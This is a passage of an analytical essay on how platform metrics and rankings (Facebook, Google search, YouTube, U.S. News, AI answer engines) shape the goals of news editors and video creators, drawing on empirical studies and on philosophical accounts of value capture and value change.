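But the test covers only the political wording of headlines, so it shows little about which stories the newspapers chose to cover. Print editions also can't serve as a record of what the newspapers valued before Facebook. If ten years of traffic figures had changed an editor's idea of an important story, that change would affect the print edition too, and Shen's comparison would miss it.

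The result for tone also doesn't prove that newsrooms had internalized negativity. Facebook had reduced the reward for political content but hadn't announced any penalty for gloomy headlines. Negative words could still attract clicks on Facebook, in search results and on the newspapers' own sites, so editors still had a reason to use them. A proper test of tone would require a platform to stop rewarding negativity and change nothing else.

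### How much of the slant came from the algorithm?

Shen also built a model to separate the influence of readers from that of Facebook. In simplified form, a reader's interest in a post is:

interest = quality + α(s − λ)² − β(s − μ)²

Here s is the post's slant, λ is the outlet's usual slant and μ is the reader's own leaning. The β term means readers dislike posts far from their own views. The α term means they like to be surprised by an outlet. Shen estimated α at about 0.23 and β at about 0.33.

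Suppose a right-leaning reader (μ = 2) sees posts of equal quality from a left-leaning paper (λ = −1). A typical post from the paper (s = −1) gains nothing for surprise and loses about 3 points (0.33 × 9) for its distance from the reader's position. A post with s = 1 gains about 0.9 points (0.23 × 4) for surprise and loses only 0.33 for distance, a net gain of about 0.6.

In the model, Facebook's algorithm predicts this interest and gives it extra weight, then adds weight of its own to both slant terms. Shen estimates that before the change, slant had about three times as much weight in Facebook's ranking as in users' own preferences. Newspapers choose whether to slant each headline left, right or not at all. According to the estimates, they slanted headlines to gain views and cared little about comments or shares.

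Shen then ran the model with different algorithms. Removing the direct weight the algorithm put on slant eliminated about 90 per cent of the slant newspapers added online. Keeping that weight but ignoring predicted engagement eliminated only 16 per cent. This suggests that a platform could remove most of the incentive for slant while still using engagement to rank posts.

The 90 per cent is a share of the slant that could be removed in the model, excluding variation that Shen treats as random. It also depends on the model's assumption that newspapers want views and Facebook's algorithm determines who gets them, so a completely neutral algorithm removes all of the removable slant almost by definition. The model can represent an editor's enjoyment of partisan headlines only as a difference in how hard it is to lean left or right. The estimate is a reasonable guide to how strong Facebook's incentive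 was, but much weaker evidence about what editors wanted.

### Didn't newspapers always chase circulation?

One could object that none of this is new. Christin (2014) writes that the need to reconcile editorial ambitions with money "is as old as journalism itself". The New York Times launched its Home and Living sections in the 1970s to attract advertisers, and the revenue helped pay for investigations and foreign correspondents. An editor who publishes a list of fish fries to fund a courthouse reporter is doing something very similar.

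Newspaper owners wanted large audiences long before Google, but this was less true of reporters. Sociologists who studied print newsrooms found that journalists ignored market research, dismissed most letters from readers as "insane", and wrote for their editors and colleagues. Some newspapers kept journalists and business staff physically apart. At the Chicago Tribune, the two groups used different lifts.

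Editors also couldn't learn much about a single story from circulation figures, because readers bought the whole paper whether they wanted the council report or the crossword. Online, each article has its own readership figure, so an editor can compare the council report with the crossword every hour. Newsrooms have long faced commercial pressure, but it now affects decisions about individual stories.

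Newsrooms also had problems before they had audience data. Petre notes that print journalists had little idea who their readers were and often imagined a member of their own family. That works badly for readers whose lives are unlike those of the journalist's relatives. Trielli cites research by Nadja Schaetz, who found that journalists can use audience data to spot misrepresentation and serve groups that news organizations have traditionally neglected, if they set out to use it fairly. For instance, an editor might discover that hundreds of people search the site each month for help with a care-home complaint and find nothing.

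Total traffic is a poor guide for serving small groups of readers. Suppose a local paper has 100,000 readers, of whom 2,000 belong to an immigrant community. A story that all 2,000 read will still rank far below one that a tenth of the other readers click on. To serve the smaller group, the editor has to look at its figures separately and then decide that its needs matter more than its share of total traffic. The data can help with the first step, but the editor needs another standard for the second.

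### What publishers did as search traffic fell

After Facebook retreated from news, publishers depended even more on Google. From 2024, Google increasingly answered questions itself, with AI-written summaries above the links. Nic Newman's *Journalism, Media, and Technology Trends and Predictions 2026*, published by the Reuters Institute, cites Chartbeat data showing that Google search traffic to more than 2,500 news sites fell by about a third in the year to November 2025. Media leaders surveyed for the report expected search traffic to fall by more than 40 per cent over the next three years.

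This was a much larger removal test than Facebook's, and publishers' survey answers suggest they were adapting by moving away from search-driven work as soon as it stopped making money. Far more planned to increase original investigations and on-the-ground reporting than to reduce them. Most of those planning to change their service journalism and general news intended to do less.

But the publishers had a new commercial reason for these plans. Original reporting had become one of the few things they could still sell, because a chatbot can list fish fries but can't sit through a trial. An editor who had always valued investigations would have given the same answers as one who only wanted subscribers. Many publishers also planned to put more effort into YouTube and TikTok, and some had begun writing for AI answer engines, so they were partly replacing one ranking system with another.

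Newsroom budgets were shrinking. Business Insider cut about a fifth of its staff in May 2025, and its chief executive said the company had to be able to survive extreme drops in traffic. It also gave up most of its shopping recommendations, which relied on search. In February 2026 The Washington Post cut about a third of its staff, closed its sports section and reduced its foreign coverage. Its executive editor, Matt Murray, told employees that the paper's search traffic had fallen by nearly half in three years. Revenue from search traffic had helped to pay for reporting that few people searched for. Editors who wanted to return to that work now had fewer reporters to do it.

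## What did YouTube's recommendations do to video creators?

YouTube's recommendations could have shaped video creators' goals from the start, which is harder to detect than a change in goals they already had. Unlike a newspaper that starts a YouTube channel, most creators began without editors or a standard for judging their work. Many were young and worked alone, and the view count on an early video may have been their first feedback from strangers.

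### What YouTube has rewarded

In a 2021 account of its ranking system, YouTube said it originally showed everyone the same page of its most popular videos. Few people watched them, and most viewing came from searches and links on other sites. The company began building personal recommendations in 2008. By 2011 it had learned that clicks did not reliably show what people wanted. Someone looking for footage of a Wimbledon match might click on a promising thumbnail and find a person in a bedroom talking about the match.

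In 2012 YouTube switched its recommendations to watch time, the number of minutes people spend watching, and views immediately fell by 20 per cent. In its announcement, YouTube admitted that the old system had rewarded videos for attracting clicks and gave "cleavage thumbnails" as an example. Some creators had already shortened their videos so that viewers would watch a larger share of each one, and others had lengthened theirs to collect more minutes. YouTube warned both groups that this might backfire and told them to avoid "questionable optimization strategies". In the same post it promised to show creators as much data on watch time as on views. YouTube then extended the change to its search results.

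Watch time is also an imperfect measure of what viewers value, since people sometimes stay up late watching videos they later regret. YouTube therefore asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the time as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. Most viewers never fill in a survey, so a model predicts what they would have answered. YouTube also overrules these signals for some subjects, because a viewer may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. Human evaluators judge samples of videos for accuracy and harm, and a model trained on their judgements demotes videos across the site that resemble those judged inaccurate or harmful.

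Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube also used such measures as goals for most of its business and technical decisions, including how it paid staff and built its recommendation system. At the time, the company was working on a new measure, "quality watch time", but had not decided how it would work.

YouTube's most recent account of its recommendations is a September 2026 interview with Todd Beaupré, its senior director of growth and discovery, described by the marketing news site PPC Land. Beaupré said the aim was long-term value to viewers, judged by whether they come back and feel that YouTube was worth their time. He said no single measure captures this, and the weight of each signal varies between people and devices. For example, a like may be more informative on a phone, where it is easy to give, than on a television. Beaupré also denied that YouTube was pushing longer videos. He said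 the system recommends them because people watch on televisions and want longer videos.

YouTube published no data to support this, and the interviewer was one of its own employees. PPC Land also points out that YouTube had recently replaced some of the long videos on its home page with Shorts, its short-video format. Outsiders can't tell how much people's viewing reflects what they wanted rather than what the page offered them.

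### What creators can see

Creators can't see how YouTube weighs these signals, but they can see views, minutes watched and the click-through rate, which is the share of people shown a thumbnail who click on it. These figures are easy to misread. Suppose YouTube shows a video to 1,000 fans and 10 per cent of them click. It then shows the video to 9,000 strangers, and 2 per cent click. The video has gained 180 viewers, but its click-through rate has dropped from 10 to 2.8 per cent, and its creator might decide the subject was a mistake. Beaupré said the rate normally falls as a video reaches people beyond its core fans, and advised creators not to read too much into overall figures.

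YouTube also builds its own measure into tools it gives creators. Since December 2025, creators have been able to test several titles for one video, and YouTube picks the title that earns the most watch time per impression. A creator who always accepts the winner follows YouTube's measure without having to understand or agree with it, much like a newsroom that tests every headline.

*Creator-friendly Algorithms* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 14 South Korean YouTube creators, half of them full-time, about what creators call "the algorithm". They described a sudden rise in views as a blessing, and some tried to repeat it by making a series of similar videos. One planned a video around her theory of what YouTube promoted, with a light subject (eating on camera), an amusing title and her own face on the thumbnail, but it did no better than usual. Another said that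 of two similar videos, one could pass a million views while the other went almost unnoticed, and concluded that only the algorithm could explain the difference.

Several creators believed that YouTube promoted stimulating videos over informative ones. Choi and colleagues couldn't check this because they had no access to the ranking system. Even a false belief can change what people make. If creators stop making videos about recycling because they think YouTube won't recommend them, they will stop getting evidence that could prove them wrong.

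### Tactics and goals

When discussing the algorithm, the Korean creators mostly described tactics. They chose topical subjects, updated the thumbnails of successful videos and avoided controversy. One had stopped posting videos on diversity, including LGBTQ subjects, because he thought advertisers might not like them. This is a serious change in content, but it doesn't show that he had come to think the subject unimportant. He also complained that the algorithm didn't favour informative videos, such as those on the environment, which he said he valued "quite a lot".

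Creators also talked about their goals. One who made music playlists avoided songs that were popular on YouTube because he wanted to express his own creativity. A cosmetics reviewer tried not to think about the algorithm for fear of losing what made her channel distinctive. Both knew what YouTube seemed to reward but followed their own standards instead. In contrast, the creator who had tested the eating video said she wanted to reach 100,000 subscribers. She defined her goal by a metric that YouTube provides, though she may have wanted the subscribers for the income they would bring.

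At first, one creator's only income came from advertising on YouTube, and he constantly thought about the algorithm. Later, companies that liked the quality of his videos began paying him to make advertisements, and he told the interviewers that he was now "okay" with low view counts. His concern with views apparently faded once he no longer needed them, as we would expect if he had only adapted to the algorithm and had not come to value views for their own sake.

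Even so, he was describing his own motives, and he now had new clients with different tastes to satisfy. Choi and colleagues also recruited only creators who were still active, earned money from their channels and had noticed effects of the algorithm, so they missed anyone who had quit because YouTube didn't reward the work they cared about.

### What happened when advertising income changed?

Two studies of German YouTube creators provide causal evidence of how creators respond to changes in advertising income. Neither covers changes in ranking, so they can't show how YouTube's recommendations affected creators.

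YouTube allowed only one advertising break in a video shorter than ten minutes, but as many as the creator wanted in a longer one. Many creators didn't know this until November 2015, when a new editing tool made the option obvious. *Advertising and Content Differentiation* (Kerkhof, 2021) followed 10,599 creators who carried advertising and whose typical video had been under ten minutes. After the tool appeared, 2,513 of them raised the share of their videos lasting between 10 and 14 minutes by at least five percentage points.

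Kerkhof tested whether the extra room for advertising made creators more likely to copy popular subjects. Creators label their videos with keywords, such as "funny" and "cat". For each month and category, Kerkhof ranked the keywords by views and called a video mainstream if it had at least one keyword from the top 1 per cent. About 45 per cent of videos qualified.

Creators who moved to longer videos seemed to make mainstream ones about as often as the rest. But this comparison could mislead, because creators keen on money might both lengthen their videos and chase popular subjects. Kerkhof therefore compared creators by how long their videos had been before the change. Those who made nine-minute videos could reach ten minutes much more easily than those who made three-minute videos, and neither group had chosen its length with the rule in mind.

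Each extra minute of earlier length made a creator about 2.9 percentage points more likely to move to longer videos. It also made their videos about 0.6 points less likely to be mainstream. If earlier length mattered only because it made the move easier, the effect of the move itself is one figure divided by the other:

−0.6 / 2.9 ≈ −0.2

The extra room for advertising therefore cut the chance that a video was mainstream by about 20 percentage points, among creators who moved to ten minutes because their videos were already close to that length. Kerkhof's explanation is that advertisements put viewers off, and a viewer annoyed by the breaks can more easily replace a video on a popular subject than one on an unusual subject. Creators also uploaded about two more videos a month, so the mainstream share fell mostly because they added videos on other subjects. Only creators with at least 1,000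 subscribers, who had more to earn, changed what they made.

This is good evidence against the idea that money from a platform makes everyone produce the same thing. Whether it makes their work more or less alike may depend on how annoying the advertisements are. Kerkhof cites a study by Sun and Zhu of a Chinese blogging site, where sharing advertising revenue pushed writers towards popular topics. The advertisements there were unobtrusive, so writers had less reason to worry that readers would leave.

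The size of the effect is less certain. The creators who gained room for advertising also started making longer videos, and longer videos may suit different subjects. In a random sample of 500 creators, the average number of ad breaks in videos of ten minutes or more rose only from 0.86 to 1.04, which seems small compared with the large shift in subject matter. Kerkhof (2024) kept the same conclusion and explanation in the published version.

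The second study is about creators who lost their advertising income. The YouTube Partner Program gives its members a share of the revenue from ads on their videos. In February 2018, after advertisers found their ads next to hate speech, YouTube limited the program to channels with at least 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing in the past year. It removed existing members who fell short, most of whom had done nothing wrong.

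*Platform Partnership Programs and Content Supply* (Abou El-Komboz, Kerkhof and Loh, 2023) used a regression discontinuity design, which compares channels just below a cut-off with those just above it. A channel with 980 subscribers is probably much like one with 1,020, so if the two groups begin to behave differently just after the rule takes effect, the rule is the likely cause. The study compared 484 creators with between 900 and 1,200 subscribers, leaving out those within ten of the cut-off in case they had manipulated their numbers. It found no clear differences between the groups in the six months before the change. The table shows the next six months.

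| | Average for all 484 creators | Estimated effect of losing access |
|---|---|---|
| Videos uploaded per month | 3.2 | −2.8 |
| Likes as a share of likes and dislikes | 91% | −4.8 points |
| Different keywords used per month | 41.6 | −25.4 |

Abou El-Komboz and colleagues conclude that the creators who lost access made fewer videos, of lower quality and on a narrower range of subjects. The evidence is strongest for the drop in the number of videos. The fall in likes, which they used to measure quality, was small enough that it could more easily be due to chance.

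The range may have narrowed simply because creators made fewer videos. On average, creators used about 13 different keywords per video. At that rate, 2.8 fewer videos would mean about 36 fewer keywords, which is more than the drop the study found. Creators could therefore have covered the same mix of subjects as before, but less often.

The creators also lost very little money. YouTube said 99 per cent of those affected had earned less than $100 in the previous year. They had a new reason to work harder, too, because they could reapply once they met the requirements. Abou El-Komboz and colleagues suggest that the creators uploaded less because they missed the status of being a YouTube partner and felt that the company no longer valued their work. This explanation fits the estimated fall in uploads, which was 3.8 videos a month among experienced creators and 0.8 among newer ones.

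If that is right, some creators had come to care about recognition that only YouTube could give them. But losing a title could hurt them even if they hadn't adopted YouTube's goals. Nobody asked these creators why they uploaded less, and some may just have decided to spend less time on an unpaid hobby.

A similar study of recommendations would need a ranking change that affected some creators much more than others. YouTube's switch to ranking by watch time in 2012 could have provided one. Creators who relied on misleading thumbnails had far more to lose than those whose viewers already watched to the end, so researchers could have compared what the two groups did next.

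### A company that defines its goal by YouTube

By September 2024 the most-subscribed channel on YouTube belonged to Jimmy Donaldson, known as MrBeast, whose videos feature expensive stunts and large cash prizes. In August 2024 another YouTuber, Rosanna Pansino, posted a 36-page guide for new employees of his production company, according to Net Influencer. Two of the company's former producers confirmed to the news site Passionfruit that the guide was genuine, and *Youtube’s MrBeast looks for ‘obsessed’ employees* (Rogelberg, 2024) reports that Business Insider also verified it with former staff. Donaldson said on a podcast in 2025 that he had written it at 22 and that most of it still applied, according to *What MrBeast wrote in 'how to succeed' handbook* (Nair, 2025).

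In *How to Succeed in MrBeast Production*, MrBeast tells new employees that their goal is to "make the best YOUTUBE videos possible", which he says doesn't mean the funniest, the best looking or the highest quality videos. He tells them to care about three numbers: the click-through rate, the average time people watch, and the average share of the video they watch. They should "just look at" the last two to find out whether a video's contents are good.

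Much of the guide covers tactics for raising these numbers. YouTube shows creators a graph of how many viewers remain at each moment. Of the 60 million people who clicked on one video, 21 million left within the first minute, so the company behind the guide puts great effort into that minute. Employees must know which minute of a video they are working on. A story about surviving in the woods should cover several days in the first three minutes, because viewers who have seen that much will want to know how it ends. Videos end abruptly so that viewers don't have time to leave early.

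Any commercial film-maker might use such tactics. The instruction to judge content by how long people watch it goes further, because it makes YouTube's figures the standard of quality. This is close to what Nguyen calls value capture.

But Donaldson also answers the question "What is the goal of our content?" with "To excite me." He writes that he would throw away a video that had cost millions if he didn't think it was good enough. He also wants every video to have a "wow factor", which he says nobody can track. For one video the company brought in a house by crane, although he admits that there were easier ways to hold viewers' attention and that, judging by the data, the crane was arguably a waste of time.

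These passages suggest that he doesn't judge videos only by the three numbers. However, he defends the crane by saying that such stunts make people watch more of his videos, and says he is excited by what he thinks will please the audience. He also spent about five years studying what spreads on YouTube, sometimes for 20 hours at a stretch. After that much practice, his excitement may predict the numbers well. If the two always agree, we can't tell from his choices which one he is following. A better test would be whether he would make a video that he loved but expected to fail.

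The guide is better evidence of what the company teaches its staff. Donaldson tells new employees to give up Netflix and Hulu and watch "tons of Youtube", and offers them $1,000 if they read the guide and pass a quiz. They also learn to check how a new video ranks against the previous nine in its first hours. Employees in their first job may never form other ideas about quality, and those who bring such ideas from television must set them aside or leave.

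Donaldson's success also makes him unusual. The top creator among millions probably had tastes that suited YouTube's ranking exceptionally well from the beginning, so we can't tell from his guide how many others think as he does.

### Did creators have an earlier goal to lose?

Some creators clearly had goals of their own. One of the Korean creators ran an educational channel and was frustrated that YouTube seemed to favor entertainment. Another wanted to develop as an artist and use his videos to send serious messages. Each could say what he had hoped to do, so a researcher could ask him in five years whether he still wanted it.

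Donaldson is a harder case because he started making videos at 13. A teenager who learns what makes a good video from view counts could be captured, in Nguyen's sense, without giving up any earlier idea of it. But almost every 13-year-old learns what is good from some audience, whether friends, teachers or a drama club. To say that YouTube changed Donaldson's goals, we would need to know what he would have wanted without it.

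A creator's early videos may provide some evidence, because they often remain online with their dates. Donaldson's videos from before his channel reached ten million subscribers would interest a researcher most, since they might show what he tried before he knew what worked. He calls them "a waste of time" for employees who want to understand the company, and recommends that they watch everything made since then.

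But early videos don't show why people made them. A better study would interview creators when they start and follow them for several years. Luck seems to play a large part in which videos take off, so some creators would have an early hit while others with similar plans and ability would not. Researchers could ask both groups what they would most like to make if nobody could see the view count. If those who had a hit with a prank now preferred pranks, while the others still wanted to make documentaries, the hit probably changed what those creators wanted. The researchers would also have to keep in touch with people who gave up. In the partner program study, about 46 per cent of the creators in the first round of data had left YouTube by the second, less than three years later.

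## When is a change of goals a loss, and when is it learning?

A video creator might set out to make documentaries, have a hit with a prank and come to prefer making pranks. That change of goals doesn't show that anything went wrong. People change what they want when they switch jobs or have children, and institutions sometimes have good reasons to drop an old purpose. Many old universities once existed largely to train clergymen, and few of their staff would want to go back. Calling a change a loss requires a standard to judge it by, and the standards that philosophers have proposed often conflict.

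### Nguyen's tailoring argument

Nguyen's objection to value capture isn't that the values come from outside or that people haven't agreed to them. He once tried to argue that capture violates autonomy, but gave up that version because it couldn't survive what other philosophers had written about how much even autonomous people depend on others. His published argument is about fit:

1. People find out which goals suit them by trying them. Nguyen takes this idea from the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who calls it practical induction. Interest and enjoyment are signs that a goal fits, while boredom and dread are signs that it doesn't.
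2. People who adjust their goals in response to these signs end up with goals suited to their own personality and circumstances, and their lives go better.
3. Institutions design metrics for a different purpose. They need figures that staff in many places can record in the same way and add together, so they leave out local detail and don't let individuals alter the formula.
4. Someone who takes over such a metric unchanged stops making adjustments. The goal will probably fit badly, even if the person chose it freely.

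Nguyen illustrates adjustment with his own experience of rock climbing. Like most beginners, he tried to work his way up the standard scale of difficulty, and he was miserable. He then looked for elegant climbs and tried to do them with as much control as he could, and he came home restored and happy. He acknowledges that other climbers do well with the difficulty scale. His argument therefore makes a bad fit between a person and a metric likely but not certain, and someone whom a metric suits may lose very little.

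A measure that can be used everywhere tends to miss local differences. The English once measured land in hides, each being as much land as an average family needed to live on. A hide was smaller in a fertile valley than in poor country, so only people who knew the area could say how large it was. A distant government could manage acres far more easily, but ten acres might feed one family well and leave another hungry.

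The difficulty with the first step is that Nguyen treats enjoyment as evidence that a goal fits, but also argues that clear scores are enjoyable in themselves because they spare people the work of deciding what matters. A creator might feel absorbed every day simply because a rising view count is fun to watch. Nguyen accepts that captured people can be energetic and wholehearted, so their enthusiasm doesn't settle whether the goal suits them. Better evidence would be whether they still enjoy the work in a month when the numbers are flat.

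### Different values for different scales

The benefits of shared metrics sometimes outweigh their drawbacks. Nguyen's examples are cutting carbon emissions and raising vaccination rates, where millions of people can achieve more by agreeing on one precise target than by each working out their own.

Even a group that sets its own targets loses some detail when it has to coordinate. Nguyen describes, in slightly fictionalized form, how humanities departments at his university worked together to resist budget cuts. They agreed to seek 5 per cent more faculty posts and a 20 per cent increase in the representation of people of colour. He also wanted to push for creative work, but nobody could think of a way to track it over the years. Nguyen uses the term "value swamping" for when targets like these come to dominate the members' own thinking. Members then lose whatever the group couldn't count,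 even though they chose the targets themselves.

Nguyen's remedy is value federalism, by analogy with countries that make some laws nationally and others locally. People would accept standard goals for projects that need them and keep those goals out of the rest of their lives. He finds it much harder to see what anyone gains when a whole society pursues the same idea of fitness or good music. A newspaper group could similarly use one traffic measure across its titles when it sells advertising, and let each newsroom decide which local stories are important.

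A climber can keep a score separate from their own goals more easily than an institution that depends on its score can. The writers at the Paris news site offered to compete for traffic but wanted their own goals set in words. This was very like value federalism, but their managers had the power to refuse it.

### Changes that people can't see

Tailoring is about whether a value fits. A second standard is whether the person could have noticed the value changing. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) applies this standard to professionals who make decisions with the help of AI. In its example, a hiring manager who believes in treating candidates fairly uses an AI filter to cut 250 applicants to five or six. If the filter is biased, the manager still believes in fairness but unknowingly acts against it.

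Suppose that over some years the manager's idea of a strong candidate moves towards whatever the filter selects. Buijsman and colleagues would call this an inauthentic value shift if the manager could not become aware of it. They reason that people can judge a new value only by comparing it with their practical identity, the central commitments that shape how they see the world and make decisions. People can't make that comparison if they can't detect the change. Philosophers disagree about what makes a change authentic, and Buijsman and colleagues offer awareness only as one plausible basic condition.

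Manipulation usually means getting someone to do a particular thing, and philosophers look at what the manipulator intended or how careless they were. The filter's designers may have wanted only to save the manager time. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, makes a similar point about social media, where it is often impossible to identify a manipulative intention behind what an algorithm shows people. Buijsman and colleagues do connect value change to manipulation, because changing people's values is an effective way to change what they do later. They consider it worse than a single trick. Someone tricked into one purchase still has the values needed to object to it, whereas someone whose values have changed may defend the new ones.

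In *Inauthentic Value Shifts*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2026) reply to two objections from Aboodi, one of which is that unnoticed value shifts are a problem only when manipulation causes them. This objection has some force, since people pick up much of their taste and manners without noticing, and few lose anything by it. Buijsman and colleagues limit their condition to shifts that a person could not detect even in principle, but that may leave very few cases, because an old diary or a blunt colleague can reveal almost any shift. The condition seems more useful as a matter of degree, so that a change deserves more suspicion the harder it is for the person to discover.

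Aboodi's other objection is that only Western, educated and wealthy societies worry about authenticity in this way. Buijsman and colleagues had argued that people elsewhere were at particular risk, because AI systems tend to reflect American values. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) supports part of that concern, finding a nearly identical individualist bias in Claude and GPT-5.4. The bias was strongest in dilemmas about gender and marriage, but the pattern reversed for questions about authority at work. Still, a family that prizes duty could object to a son's growing individualism whether or not he had noticed it, and their objection need not involve authenticity, because they would be objecting to the new value itself.

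The two standards can conflict. Someone who buys a fitness tracker hoping to become obsessed with steps knows what is happening, but may end up with a goal that suits them badly. An editor who reads search data for years might come to care, without noticing the change, about families trying to complain about care homes, and that concern might suit the newspaper very well. In *Automated Influence and Value Collapse*, White agrees with Nguyen about where to look for the harm. White builds on Nguyen's related theory of value collapse, in which very explicit values discourage people from exploring others, and rejects the common view that automated influence is harmful because people have little control over it.

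### Sour grapes

Adaptive preferences form when people unconsciously stop wanting what they can't have. The social theorist Jon Elster explained them in *Sour Grapes* (1983) using the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Similarly, an editor whose paper has closed its investigations desk might come to believe that investigations were always overrated, which is less painful than wanting them back. This is different from a newsroom's adaptation to a search engine, in which the goals stay the same.

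Elster distinguished this from learning by asking what happens when the option returns. If the fox finds a ladder and wants the grapes again, it had learned nothing about how they taste. A person who has lived in both the city and the country and learned which suits them better should keep that preference wherever they live next.

This limits what a removal test can establish. Suppose an editor still prefers searchable stories after traffic stops earning the paper money. That preference could persist because the ranking captured the editor, or because the editor learned from it that readers badly needed a clear guide to school admissions.

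### Experiences that change the judge

The philosopher L. A. Paul has argued that some experiences change people in ways they can't reliably judge by their earlier standards. *Epistemically Transformative Experience* (Friedman, 2015) quotes Paul's two definitions. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches something that a person could learn only by having it, such as what durian fruit tastes like. It is personally transformative if it substantially changes the person's core preferences or sense of self. Becoming a parent, the standard example, does both. Paul (2019) imagines an invitation to become a vampire. A friend who has accepted can describe the new life, but no human can know beforehand what it will be like.

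*Expanding Transformative Experience* (2019) argues that many transformative experiences build up gradually. Ten years of publishing to a large audience could be one of them. In a passage that Rushton quotes in *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*, Paul also finds value in discovering how one's preferences evolve, even when a choice leads to hardship. On this view, a person's old preferences shouldn't automatically take priority over the new ones, because the person knew less when they held them.

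### Three yardsticks and one creator

Legal scholars have met the same problem with nudges, which are ways of presenting choices that steer people without forcing them. Many nudges are meant to make people better off by their own judgment. Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, finds this test straightforward when people already have clear preferences or want help with self-control, but ambiguous when the nudge produces the preference. Collins (2018), in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, quotes Sunstein's example of Mary, whose employer automatically enrols her in a cheap, basic health plan. She likes it and doesn't want to switch, but in a parallel world where she starts with the expensive plan, she is just as content with that. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, conclude that for transformative experiences the test may give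 no single answer, because people might be happy either way.

There are at least three ways to judge a change of goals: by the person's earlier preferences, by their later ones, or by what they would endorse if they knew how the change came about. For example, an 18-year-old who thinks comedy is a waste of time might start a video channel to make documentaries about local history. Few people watch the documentaries, but a short comic sketch, made as a joke, gets two million views. By 25 the creator makes only comedy, finds the old documentaries dull and is happy.

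This change is a loss judged by the creator's earlier preferences. But at 18 the creator had never made a stranger laugh, and may have picked up the contempt for comedy from an admired teacher. If we judged changes by such opinions, nothing that a person's younger self would have disliked could count as learning.

Judged by the creator's later preferences, the change is a success, but this test has the same weakness as Mary's contentment. If a documentary had been the lucky hit, the creator might now be equally happy with documentaries and still look down on comedy. If the creator would have approved of either outcome, that approval can't help anyone choose between them. Finding documentaries dull after nobody watched them may also be partly sour grapes.

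Suppose someone explains to the creator how the change came about, including how much depended on luck and what YouTube rewarded. If the creator is still glad, this is an endorsed change, one that a person accepts after learning its causes. This seems the best of the three yardsticks because it takes account of the person's experience and also gives them a chance to object. But a creator who has come to judge all work by its views will approve of the process that brought the views. The explanation could also embarrass a creator into rejecting a real talent for comedy just because an algorithm helped reveal it.

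A person's endorsement of a new goal is more convincing when they can still appreciate what they gave up. The creator could spend a few months making a documentary, with enough money that its view count didn't matter, and then decide. Even then, they couldn't judge as they would have if they had never had a hit video.

### When the old goals were worse

Professionals' original goals can serve the professionals rather than their students or clients. Suppose the professors at a law school think their job is to produce subtle legal scholarship, while many of their students fail the bar exam and can't find work. U.S. News then adopts its current formula, which rewards jobs and bar results. The professors start helping students pass, at first to raise the school's rank, but after a few years they sincerely believe that a good law school gets its graduates into work. They have internalized part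 of the ranking's objective, and most of their students would consider the change an improvement.

Nguyen's argument is weakest in cases like this. He extends practical induction to groups, as long as there are accessible signs of how well the group is doing, and argues that a group knows its own circumstances better than a distant institution can. But a faculty can flourish while its students do badly, and part of what it knows is how to keep itself comfortable. If an institution exists to serve other people, its goals have to fit those people as well as the staff. A crude outside number may be what first makes the staff pay attention to the people they serve. The number can still distort the work later, for instance if the school starts turning away applicants who might struggle with the exam.

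Outsiders have good grounds to judge a law school's goals, because its students bear the consequences, but much weaker grounds to judge what another person enjoys. Nguyen describes a relative's long European holiday with two friends who wore fitness trackers. The friends refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they were short of their daily goal. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship. He may be right, but he heard the story from the person they had disappointed. Perhaps the friends had never liked opera and used their step goal as an excuse to go for a walk instead.

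*Behavioral Welfare Economics* argues for humility about such judgements and for respecting people's choices by default. That is sensible, particularly when the critic just has different tastes, but it isn't completely neutral. Accepting whatever people now want also accepts the influence of any company that helped to shape it. People can examine that influence without letting anyone overrule their choices. The couple with the trackers could leave them at home for the first week of their next holiday and see whether they missed the steps or the dinners.

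## What happens to content when AI systems do the ranking?

A search engine lists links and leaves the reader to choose among them. An answer engine, such as ChatGPT with web search or the AI Overviews at the top of Google's results, retrieves pages and writes an answer from them. The reader may never open the pages. As the Reuters Institute's *The information ecosystem is being redrawn by AI* points out, the answer might use one or two sentences of a 2,000-word essay, or only its meaning.

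### How an answer engine picks its sources

For each question, the system either searches the web or answers from what the model learned in training. If it searches, it retrieves a set of candidate pages, ranks them and passes the top few to a language model, which writes the answer and cites some of them. Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a critical survey of 45 studies, expresses a page's chance of appearing as a product:

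chance of citation = chance of a search × chance of retrieval if there is a search × chance of citation if retrieved

Suppose ChatGPT searches the web to answer 40 per cent of questions on a subject, retrieves a newspaper's page in 20 per cent of those searches, and cites the page half the time it retrieves it. The newspaper then appears in 4 per cent of answers, but a consultant who counted only the answers for which ChatGPT retrieved the page would report 50 per cent. Martinez cites a study, based on a small set of Swiss queries, in which ChatGPT didn't search in 57.8 per cent of runs.

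AI systems often don't cite the websites that Google ranks highly. Chen, Wang and colleagues, in *Navigating the Shift*, put 1,000 consumer questions, such as which smartphones are most reliable, to Google and four AI systems. On average, only 4 to 15 per cent of the websites that appeared in either Google's top ten or an AI system's citations appeared in both. In a separate set of electronics queries, forums and social media made up 34 per cent of Google's results but only 8 per cent of GPT-4o's citations and 1 per cent of Claude's. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since, so the figures have probably changed.

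A model's training also affects its rankings. In GPT-4o's rankings of well-known products, 16 per cent of the names didn't appear in the text it had retrieved. Chen and colleagues also swapped two names throughout the retrieved text, which moved well-known names by an average of 2.6 places and obscure ones by 4.6. A famous brand can therefore appear in an answer almost regardless of what its website says, while a small firm depends more on what the model retrieves.

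### Generative engine optimization

Generative engine optimization (GEO) means shaping content so that AI systems cite or recommend it. *GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term and tested nine ways of rewriting a page, such as adding statistics or adopting a more authoritative tone. The researchers collected 10,000 queries, gave GPT-3.5 the top five Google results for each, and rewrote one of the five. They measured each source's share of the words in the answer, giving more weight to words near the beginning.

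Pages had an average share of 19.3 per cent before rewriting. Adding quotations raised it to 27.2 per cent. Stuffing the page with words from the query, which had worked on AltaVista, lowered it to 17.7 per cent.

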